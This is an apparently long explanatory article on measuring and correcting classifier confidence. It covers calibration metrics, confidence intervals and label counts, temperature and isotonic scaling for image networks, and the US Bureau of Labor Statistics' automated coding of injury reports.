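# Uncertainty Estimates from Labelled Data in Deployed Classifiers, and Why General-Purpose Language Models Still Need Them

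## What a classifier's confidence means and how labels test it

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter separates spam from wanted messages, and hospital software might mark a scan as urgent or routine. All classifiers make mistakes, so the people who rely on one need to know how often it is wrong and which of its outputs to doubt. They find out by comparing its answers with labels, which are the answers people accept as correct. A label may come from an expert's judgement, a laboratory test or a later event.

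Much of the method for testing a classifier's confidence is older than machine learning, and its best-known score was developed for weather forecasters. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major measures of how well stated probabilities match results. General-purpose language models, which learn from a broad range of text, can sort messages from written instructions alone, so an organisation can now deploy a classifier without collecting any of the labels needed to test its confidence.

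### One message at 90% confidence

Classifiers are commonly used in customer support, for example to decide which team gets a message about a parcel that has not arrived. Zendesk's support software uses a machine-learning model to predict what each new message is about and to indicate how likely that prediction is to be accurate. Dialogflow, Google's tool for building chatbots, scores each possible purpose of a message from 0.0 to 1.0. According to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, Dialogflow accepts the highest-scoring purpose if its score reaches a configurable threshold, and otherwise looks for a fallback.

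Suppose the software files the parcel message under "delivery" with a confidence of 90%, and the threshold is 85%. No employee looks at the message before the delivery team receives it. Confidence here is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a system assigns to its answer being right. GPTZero, a company that sells a detector of machine-written text, defines this number explicitly on its help page *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?* There, 90% means that the detector is right 90% of the time on similar documents.

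So the 90% describes a group of answers. The parcel message either belongs with the delivery team or it does not, so checking it alone can never show that 90% was the correct figure. Checking ten answers gives a better test. If a system gives ten answers at 70% confidence and seven are right, then, as Lane points out, its confidence matches the results perfectly for those ten, although three customers were sent to the wrong team.

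The word "similar" in GPTZero's definition matters just as much. A score that was reliable for an online shop's messages last year may be unreliable for a bank's messages, or for the shop's own messages after a courier strike. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to test a system and the data it receives in use.

The confidence of a single answer is easy to confuse with the average error rate and with statistical uncertainty. If the software misfiles 12 of every 100 messages over a month, its average error rate is 12%, but that does not help decide whether the parcel message is among the 12. Statistical uncertainty arises because nobody labels every message, so the 12% is an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. A company with 100,000 labels may have a very precise estimate of a high error rate. If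 it has only ten labels, it hardly knows how often its system is right, even if the system shows 99% confidence on every answer. Estimates of calibration also have a margin of error, often a wider one, because only the answers near 90% confidence help to show whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of right answers. In a well-calibrated classifier, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting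 as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In medicine, the calculation is the same, but it usually compares the predicted risks of people who have a disease with those of people who do not.

A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated, meaning that its stated risks don't match the true ones. Suppose three groups of patients have true risks of a disease of 5%, 10% and 20%, and a model reports 20%, 40% and 80%. The model ranks the groups correctly, and because AUROC depends only on order, it is as high as if the model had reported the true risks. But a doctor who treats everyone with a reported risk above 30% would treat two groups in which most people are healthy. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes this failure and cites a review in which 63% of models came with a figure for discrimination,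 which measures how well a model ranks cases, and only 36% with one for calibration.

Conversely, a program can be perfectly calibrated but useless. Suppose that 60% of the shop's messages concern delivery, and that a program files every message under "delivery" without reading it. It always reports 60% confidence, which is the base rate, or overall frequency, of that class. The program is right 60% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But its AUROC is 0.5, and the staff cannot use its confidence to pick out the messages that need a second look.

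Poor calibration is often easier to repair than a failure to distinguish between messages. With enough labels, an analyst can recalibrate the scores by fitting a function that turns a reported 80% into the observed 20%. But if a classifier gives every message the same score, no function of that score can tell the messages apart.

### Two scores on one table

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. In symbols,

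ECE = Σ w × |a − c|

where the sum runs over the groups, w is a group's share of all answers, a is its accuracy and c is its average confidence. The invented table below covers 200 support messages for which the shop has labels.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |

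The groups hold 20%, 30% and 50% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. The difference between average confidence (79.5%) and overall accuracy (74%) is smaller, at 5.5 points, because confidence is too low in the 60% group and too high in the other two, and these errors partly cancel when averaged.

ECE is popular because it is easy to compute and draw, but Lane lists several weaknesses. The program that always reports the base rate gets a perfect ECE of zero. Real systems produce confidences on a continuous scale, so an analyst has to divide them into groups, commonly 10, 15 or 20 of equal width. A tiny change in one score can move an answer into a different group, and some groups may be nearly empty. The measured ECE also falls as the number of labelled examples rises, even when the system's calibration stays the same, so it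 is risky to compare an ECE from 200 examples with one from 20,000.

The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average squared distance between confidence and result:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Here N is the number of answers, c is the confidence of one answer, and y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. In the table, the 90% group contributes 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 = 17.0. The 75% group contributes 42 × 0.0625 + 18 × 0.5625 = 12.75, and the 60% group contributes 26 × 0.16 + 14 × 0.36 = 9.2. The total is 38.95, and dividing by the 200 answers gives a Brier score of about 0.195.

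On its own that number is hard to read. In 1973, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) recounts, Murphy showed how to split it into parts:

Brier score = calibration loss − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration loss is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy, here 0.00625. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall 74%, here 0.0039. It grows when the system separates answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. Uncertainty is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924, the score of a system that gives every answer 74% confidence. Uncertainty plus calibration loss minus resolution equals the system's score, 0.19475.

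The split, unlike the table, shows that this system scores slightly worse than one that assigns 74% confidence to every answer, because its overconfidence raises the Brier score more than its modest ability to rank answers lowers it. Across all 7,696 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the AUROC is 0.59. If the shop replaced the reported 60%, 75% and 90% with 65%, 70% and 80%, the ranking would stay the same and the Brier score would fall to about 0.189.

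The same split can change which of two systems someone chooses. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives an example in which XGBoost, a learning method that combines many decision trees, had worse discrimination than logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. Splitting the score showed that XGBoost's discrimination was only slightly worse and its calibration was much better.

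### What a count of labels can establish

All these figures come from samples. Suppose that the shop labels 50 messages and finds 45 sorted correctly. The estimate is 90%, but another 50 messages would probably have given a different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this: it is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. (The word "confidence" has a different sense here from the confidence that a system attaches to its answer.) For a share p of n labels, Wilson's interval is

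( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

If a shop's classifier gets 45 out of 50 labelled examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. The shop has good evidence that the classifier is right more than 75% of the time, but too few labels to tell whether its accuracy is 82% or 94%.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works for large samples but fails for small ones, especially when accuracy is high. If 20 of 20 answers are right, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while Wilson's interval runs from 84% to 100%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argued for reporting intervals in tests of language models and computed them from the central limit theorem, the basis of the simple formula. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked that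 approach on simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found far larger failures with fewer than 50 examples, where intervals sometimes contained the true value 60% of the time or less. Bowyer et al. and Anglin both found Wilson's interval reliable.

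The number of labels needed rises quickly as the required precision increases. The next table gives the numbers that Anglin calculates for a 95% interval, using a formula closely related to Wilson's.

| True share | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the margin takes roughly three to four times as many labels. The same arithmetic applies inside each confidence group, which has fewer labels than the whole sample, so calibration is harder to establish than accuracy. In the shop's 200 messages, the 90% group had 80 right out of 100, which gives an interval of 71% to 87%. The reported 90% is above that interval, so chance would not easily explain the gap. The intervals for the 60% group (50% to 78%) and the 75% group (57% to 80%) both contain the reported confidence, so the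 5-point gaps in those groups may be due to chance.

A sample with no errors needs a different calculation. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n independent answers are all right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 4.9%. A system with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore rarely pass 300 checks without a mistake, so the shop can put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The general form is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It sets the upper limit at 3/n when there are no errors in n cases. To support an error rate below 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 labelled answers, all of them right.

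These formulas are valid only if the labelled messages are a random sample of the messages the system will sort. Messages that staff forwarded, or short and clear ones that are quick to label, may be much easier to sort than the rest. The draws should also be independent, because each message adds less information when many come from the same few customers. Anglin corrects for this by dividing the number of labels by 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the average number of messages per customer and ρ measures how much the system's success varies between customers. With ρ at 0.1 and 30 messages per customer, the divisor is 3.9, so 500 labels count for about 128. Finally, the labels must not have been used to tune the system. A shop that adjusts its threshold until the system does well on 50 messages will overestimate the system's performance if it tests on those same 50.

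The labels must also be right. If the labeller gets 5% of the messages wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to be about 95% accurate, and more labels of the same quality will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Anglin notes that experts can reasonably disagree, so researchers may prefer to report agreement between the machine and a person without treating either as the truth. A count of zero errors is especially suspect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, similarly advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm before trusting a report that a drug caused none.

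### What a flag is worth

Accuracy is a poor summary when the class of interest is rare. Suppose the shop wants software to flag urgent messages, such as a report that a charger has caught fire, and 2% of messages are truly urgent. That share is the prevalence. Sensitivity, which researchers who work with text usually call "recall", is the share of urgent messages that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it leaves unflagged.

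Take a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and 10,000 messages. Of the 200 urgent ones the system flags 180. Of the 9,800 others it wrongly flags 5%, which is 490. The staff receive 670 flagged messages, and 180 of them are urgent, so the probability that a flagged message is truly urgent is 180/670, or 27%. This probability is the positive predictive value, or "precision" in the literature on text. In general,

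positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all messages that are urgent and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged. If 20% of messages were urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a predictive value of 82%. A supplier can therefore quote a predictive value that is correct for one customer's mix of messages and badly wrong for another's. Accuracy would have hidden this problem. The system above is 94.9% accurate, which is lower than the 98% accuracy of a program that never flags anything.

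The threshold also affects these figures. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations for using custom text classification* explains that a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and advises users to test their chosen threshold on real data from the intended use. That test needs many labels when the class is rare. Only urgent messages count towards sensitivity, and by Anglin's figures, estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points takes 145 of them. If 2% of messages are urgent, a random sample would need about 7,250 messages to include that many. Labelling only the flagged messages takes less work and gives the predictive value, but it leaves sensitivity unknown because the missed urgent messages are all among those nobody checked.

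### Who already has labels

Developers need labelled data to build a conventional classifier. Microsoft's *custom text classification transparency note* describes a service, with ticket sorting among its suggested uses, in which developers tag texts with the correct class and a model learns from the tags. Some of the tagged texts are kept out of training and used to test the model, which gives developers a first estimate of its error rate with little extra work. That estimate may still be a poor guide to later use if the tagged texts are old or unrepresentative.

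A language model that works from instructions removes the need to label training data, but without that labelling there is no test set either. Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide to sorting support messages with the company's Claude models, lists limited labelled training data among the reasons to choose such a model and describes a few dozen labelled examples as enough. The sample instructions have the model give its reasoning and a category, but no confidence. A company that follows them gets a plausible answer to every message but no number to set a threshold on. A large archive of unlabelled messages cannot fill the gap by itself, because without further assumptions it is compatible with very different error rates.

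Anthropic's guide still calls for a test, listing a sample of past tickets as a prerequisite and providing evaluation code that compares the model's category with the actual one for each test case. A shop therefore still needs labels for testing, even though it no longer needs them for training. The guide's example of a clear target is 95% accuracy out of 100 tests. By Wilson's formula, 95 right out of 100 gives an interval of 89% to 98%, so a shop that just meets the target could still be misfiling one message in ten. The result would also apply only to the instructions tested. Anthropic reports raising accuracy from 71% to 93% by finding similar past examples for each message and adding them to the instructions. A shop that makes such a change has to measure accuracy again.

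## Image networks: correcting overconfident scores with held-out labels

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems and found that neural networks' probabilities already closely matched how often the outcomes occurred. Correcting them afterwards barely helped and may have done slight harm. Over the next twelve years, networks grew from a few layers to more than a hundred and became much better at recognising photographs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that these larger networks were badly overconfident, but that fitting a single number on a few thousand labelled images removed most of this error.

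### Two networks on the same photographs

The clearest comparison in the 2017 paper uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Guo and colleagues trained LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet. LeNet classified 55% of the test images correctly, and its average confidence was close to 55%. The ResNet classified 72% correctly, but its ECE was 16.5 percentage points. If its confidence was too high at every level, as the paper's diagram suggests, its average confidence was about 89%. A user who trusted that figure would have expected about 11 errors per 100 photographs, but the ResNet made 28.

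Other networks had the same fault to a lesser degree. Guo and colleagues tested networks on six image datasets and four text datasets, and ECE was typically between 4 and 10 points. It was below 1 point only for photographs of house numbers and for Reuters news articles, two easy tasks on which the networks had error rates of 2% and 3%.

Training probably causes this overconfidence. It reduces the log loss, which for each image is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. A large network soon classifies almost every training image correctly. After that, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence, and the higher confidence carries over to new images, on which it still makes mistakes. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose. A developer who picks the most accurate version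 of a network may therefore pick an overconfident one. Guo and colleagues found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in those trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, but did not claim to have shown causes.

### Three ways to correct a score

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and temperature scaling recalibrate a network's scores without changing the network. Each method fits a function to the scores, which requires a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not see in training. If the network's scores separate the classes perfectly on its training images, a function fitted to those images would turn every score into 0% or 100%.

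John Platt published his method in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities. Platt scaling passes the raw score z through a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The number a sets how steep the curve is, and b moves it left or right. Fitting the curve means finding the a and b that make the labels in the calibration set most probable. To guard against overfitting, Platt replaced the targets of 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones with (P + 1)/(P + 2) and 1/(N + 2), where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 30 positives and 70 negatives, the targets are 0.97 and 0.014, so a small calibration set cannot push the curve all the way to 0 or 1.

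Isotonic regression drops the assumption of an S shape and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose that an analyst has six labelled images, sorted by the network's confidence:

| Confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After pooling | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The method starts with each image's label as its estimate, then pools neighbours whose estimates are out of order. The image at 70% has an estimate of 1 and the one at 80% has 0, so the method gives both the average, 0.5. The image at 60% has an estimate of 1, which is now higher than theirs, so the method pools all three and gives each 0.67. The estimates are now in order, with steps at 0%, 67% and 100%. The top step shows how the method overfits, because it assigns a probability of 100% on the evidence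 of two images.

Temperature scaling is the simplest of the three. A network produces a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before that conversion:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ/T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

The sum runs over all the classes. Suppose a network scores a photograph 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". With T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the probability of "cat" is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 55.6, or 98%. With T = 2, it is e² ÷ (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 88%. "Cat" still has the higher score, so the answer stays the same. A T below 1 raises confidence.

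The best T is the one that gives the lowest average log loss on the calibration set. If 100 labelled photographs all received scores of 4 and 0, and 88 of them show cats, the average log loss at T = 1 is 0.88 × 0.018 + 0.12 × 4.018 = 0.50, most of it from the 12 confident mistakes. At T = 2 it is 0.37, and at T = 4, where confidence drops to 73%, it rises to 0.43. The best value is therefore close to 2. Real images have many different scores, but the search is the same and takes a computer a fraction of a second.

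With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a equal to 1/T and b fixed at 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. In this case, temperature scaling keeps the images in the same order by confidence, so AUROC does not change.

### How many labels a correction needs

The next table gives results from Guo and colleagues, with ECE in percentage points. Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by computing each class's corrected score from the original scores of all classes.

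| Network and data | Calibration images | Before | Temperature | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 2,897 | 9.19 | 1.85 | 5.22 | 21.13 |
| DenseNet-161, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 25,000 | 6.28 | 1.99 | 5.18 | no result |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 5,000 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

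Temperature scaling did best on most of the image tasks. The other methods are more flexible, but they need more labels. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, too many to estimate reliably from 5,000 images, so it left the network worse calibrated than before. Isotonic regression fits a separate step function for each class, and with 5,000 images in 100 classes, each function has only about 50 images of its own class. On CIFAR-10, with about 500 images per class, isotonic regression matched temperature scaling.

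Some corrections also change which class the network predicts. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed share of positives among examples with similar scores. On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, it raised DenseNet's error rate from 23% to 48%, because the coarse new probabilities often ranked a different class highest.

Temperature scaling hardly overfits, but it can correct only a general excess or shortage of confidence. If a network is overconfident about birds and underconfident about cars, a single T cannot correct both. Platt scaling works only if the distortion is roughly S-shaped. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it suited support vector machines and boosted trees but not naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent evidence and so pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Isotonic regression worked better for naive Bayes. They calibrated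 every model on 1,000 cases and warned that isotonic regression does worse than Platt scaling when data is scarce.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared four corrections on ImageNet, where a version of isotonic regression that leaves the classifier's answers unchanged did better than temperature scaling. On four sets of medical images, including one with only 780 breast ultrasound scans, temperature scaling was among the most reliable. Someone with a few hundred labels should therefore probably use a correction that fits only one or two numbers, and try isotonic regression only with thousands of labels and few classes.

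### Newer networks and the opposite error

Guo and colleagues wrote that calibration was getting worse as networks became more accurate. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of small patches, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Within most families, the larger models still had slightly higher calibration error. The amount of training data made little difference. One ResNet had an ECE of 1.85 points after temperature scaling whether it was first trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

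Hekler and colleagues then found underconfidence in a later generation of networks. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly, but its confidence was too low, giving it an ECE of 9.4 points. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of only 3.8 points. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 1.6 and 2.1 points, respectively. Convolutional networks were also better calibrated than transformers on the medical images, in both generations.

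A network's age and accuracy are therefore poor guides to whether its confidence is too high or too low. Fitting T on the calibration set shows which, since T comes out above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one. Temperature scaling has held up better than the original diagnosis of overconfidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) still describes it as the simplest and most effective method of its kind.

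### How many labels it takes to check the result

Fitting one number takes few labels, but showing that the corrected confidence is right takes more. The usual estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) has two biases that work in opposite directions.

Grouping answers by confidence can hide errors in the confidence scores. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of answers at 85% and 95% confidence, and the system is right on 95% of the answers at 85% confidence and 85% of those at 95%. The group's average confidence and its accuracy are both 90%, so the measured gap is zero although every answer's confidence is 10 points off. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that grouping can lower the calibration error but never raise it. They showed this on an ImageNet network after Platt scaling, using 25,000 labelled images for the measurement. The calibration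 error seemed to be about 2 points with 15 groups, but it was at least twice that with finer groups.

However, finer groups have fewer labels each, so chance alone can create gaps between confidence and accuracy. If we divide 1,000 labelled answers from a perfectly calibrated classifier, all given at around 80% confidence, into ten groups of 100, each group's accuracy will miss 80% by about 3 points on average. The measured ECE will then be about 3 points, although the true ECE is zero. With 10,000 labels in ten groups, the measured ECE falls to about 1 point. This effect can even reverse a conclusion, as Minderer and colleagues found when their more accurate ResNets looked better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones depending on the number of groups.

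Part of this bias is easy to remove. Kumar and colleagues took up a correction from weather forecasting that subtracts the gap expected from chance alone:

squared calibration error = Σ w × [ (a − c)² − a(1 − a)/(m − 1) ]

Here w is a group's share of the answers, a its accuracy, c its confidence and m its number of labels. The formula assumes that all answers in a group have the same confidence, as in the invented table of 200 support messages. The correction reduces the calibration loss in that table from 0.00625 to 0.0032, so about half of the apparent miscalibration is what chance would produce in a sample of that size. Kumar and colleagues proved that the uncorrected estimate needs labels roughly in proportion to the number of groups, while the corrected one needs them in proportion to the square root of the number of groups. Going from 25 groups to 100 therefore takes about twice as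 many labels with the correction, compared with four times as many without it.

"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" also proposed a correction that is easier to check. It fits a smooth curve, as Platt scaling does, then divides the scores into groups of equal size and reports the average of the curve within each group. Because the system can then give only a limited set of confidence values, grouping its answers to measure calibration error no longer hides some of that error. With 1,000 labels and 100 groups per class on CIFAR-10, this method had 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. The drawback is that confidence is less fine-grained, since all answers in a group get the same number.

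### What a guarantee costs

Some users might want a guarantee instead of an estimate. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues at Spotify, December 2025) presents a method that gives an upper limit on the calibration error of two-class systems. The limit holds with a chosen probability, at any sample size and for any distribution of scores. Bringing the limit close to the true error takes about ten million labelled examples, and the paper gives the remaining margin as about 0.02 in one place and about 0.01 in another.

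A classifier's true accuracy could be different at every confidence value, and labels can be used to measure it only at the values where they fall. In principle, a system could be right 95% of the time at 0.801 confidence and 60% of the time at 0.802. Without some limit on such swings, no number of labels is enough to estimate accuracy at every value. Ciosek and colleagues limit them by adding a small random disturbance of around 0.016 to each score, which blends neighbouring scores. This hardly changed AUROC in tests on film reviews, spam and photographs.

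Even so, the limit is loose enough to let accuracy climb from 0% to 100% while confidence rises by about 0.03. A guarantee has to cover that possibility, so it needs many labels in every narrow slice of the confidence scale. The margin shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many when estimating a simple percentage. At that rate, ten thousand labels would leave a margin of 10 to 20 points.

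In real classifiers, a higher score usually goes with a higher chance of being right. A practical estimate that relies on this needs far fewer labels than one that doesn't. Ciosek and colleagues compared methods on four artificial examples with known calibration error. The ordinary grouped ECE was highly competitive on three of them, but on the fourth it was badly wrong and did not improve with more data. The ordinary estimate is therefore reasonable for most systems, but users can't tell from its output when it is badly wrong.

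Many users also don't need the whole calibration curve. A clinic that acts without review only on answers above 90% confidence needs to know only how accurate those answers are. That is a single percentage, and estimating it requires no assumption about smoothness. By Anglin's figures, 145 labels are enough to estimate a percentage near 90% to within 5 points. Doing the same for ten confidence groups would take about 1,450 labels, several thousand times fewer than the guarantee requires.

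### When the images change

All these numbers depend on the calibration images resembling the ones the network will classify in use. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when they do not. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fitted T on clean images, and then measured ECE on 80 distorted versions of the test images, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They also tested a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, simulating change by replacing some of the input categories at random.

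They compared temperature scaling with an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives ECE in percentage points across the altered versions of each dataset. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions met or exceeded.

| Altered data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
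| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Ad clicks, median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.1 |

On the images, temperature scaling still reduced the errors in confidence, but large ones remained under heavy distortion. In the cat example, a T of 2 is right for scores of 4 and 0 if 88% of photographs with those scores show cats. If the network gives the same scores to blurred photographs and only 60% of those show cats, the corrected confidence is 28 points too high. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the errors larger. Ensembles did best on the images. They require running several networks, though Ovadia and colleagues found that five gave most of the benefit.

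Newer networks handle distortion better, but correcting their scores on clean images can make their calibration worse on distorted ones. Hekler and colleagues found that distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, so a network that starts out underconfident moves closer to good calibration as its images get worse. Temperature scaling on clean images removes the underconfidence that offset this effect. For EVA, one of the newer networks, it increased ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest distortion strength and by 3.4 points at the highest.

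Some inputs belong to none of the classes, and correcting the score cannot make the answer right for them. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained to read handwritten digits on images from outside the digit dataset, and most methods still gave highly confident answers.

For images that do belong to one of the classes, new labels can correct the network's confidence. Kumar and colleagues point out that a small labelled sample from the new conditions is enough to refit a correction with so few parameters. But someone first has to notice that conditions have changed, which may be hard to tell from the network's confidence.

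## Injury reports at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics: choosing what the machine may decide alone

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a yearly Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII), in which employers describe in a few sentences how their workers got hurt. The Bureau codes each description for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event and the source (the object or substance that did the harm). Before the 2014 survey, staff assigned every code by hand. A classifier now assigns most of them, and staff handle the reports on which its confidence is low. To choose the confidence level below which staff take over, the Bureau compared the classifier with its own staff on 1,000 reports that a panel of experts had recoded.

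### From hand coding to a neural network

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives a typical report. A registered nurse was helping a patient into a wheelchair when the patient slipped, and the nurse strained a muscle in the lower back trying to catch her. The Bureau codes this as 29-1141 (registered nurse), 1233 (strain), 322 (lower back), 7143 (overexertion in catching) and 574 (patient). The survey then collected about 300,000 such reports a year.

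Coding a report by hand took about five minutes. With 250,000 reports a year, that came to more than 20,000 hours, or the full-time work of ten people, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing* (Measure, 2013). The work is also difficult because coders have to choose among 840 occupations, 440 events and 1,400 sources, often from a vague description.

The Bureau already had a large stock of coded reports from past surveys, so it could train a classifier without paying for new labels. The first model, a logistic regression, treats each word as present or absent and learns how strongly that word counts for or against each code. For a new report, it adds up the weights for each code and converts the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. In Measure's simplified example with three codes, the job title "assistant mechanic" gets probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70%, and the program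 assigns the code with 70%.

Such a model has trouble with word order and spelling. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, contrasts "A man fell on a car" with "A car fell on a man", which contain the same words, and gives "lansaper" as a spelling of "landscaper". From 2018 the Bureau used a neural network that builds each word from its letters and then processes the words in order. The 2017 version was trained on about 1.2 million coded reports and assigned all the codes together. In 2021 the Bureau moved to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The Bureau took a model that others had trained on general text and trained it further on injury reports.

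The percentages of automatically assigned codes in the next table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Body part | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 59 | 74 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 |
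| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 |

The Bureau automated the coding of occupation first and of events and sources last. In a 2019 interview with Nextgov (*How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data*), Measure said that staff now had more time to chase companies for responses and to review codes.

The Bureau gives no reason for the drops in 2020 and 2023. Unfamiliar reports, such as Covid-19 cases in 2020, may have lowered the program's confidence. A change in the code lists would also send work back to staff. Measure warned in 2017 that new versions of the occupation and injury codes might force a return to hand coding until the Bureau had enough reports coded the new way.

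### Program and staff on the same reports

In 2013, Measure could compare the first model only with codes that staff had already recorded. On 10,000 reports, the model matched the recorded occupation 80% of the time and the recorded event 49% of the time. These figures were hard to judge because nobody knew how often the recorded codes were right. Measure therefore had three people independently recode each of 1,000 reports. These coders matched the recorded occupation 66% of the time and the recorded event 47% of the time, so the model agreed with past coding at least as often as another person did.

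Measuring how often two coders agree does not show which one is right when they differ, so the Bureau built a sample with better labels, which it calls a gold standard. It drew 1,000 reports at random from the 2011 survey, hid the recorded codes and sent each report to three coding experts in different regions. The experts worked independently, and any two of them agreed on average only 70.4% of the time. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements.

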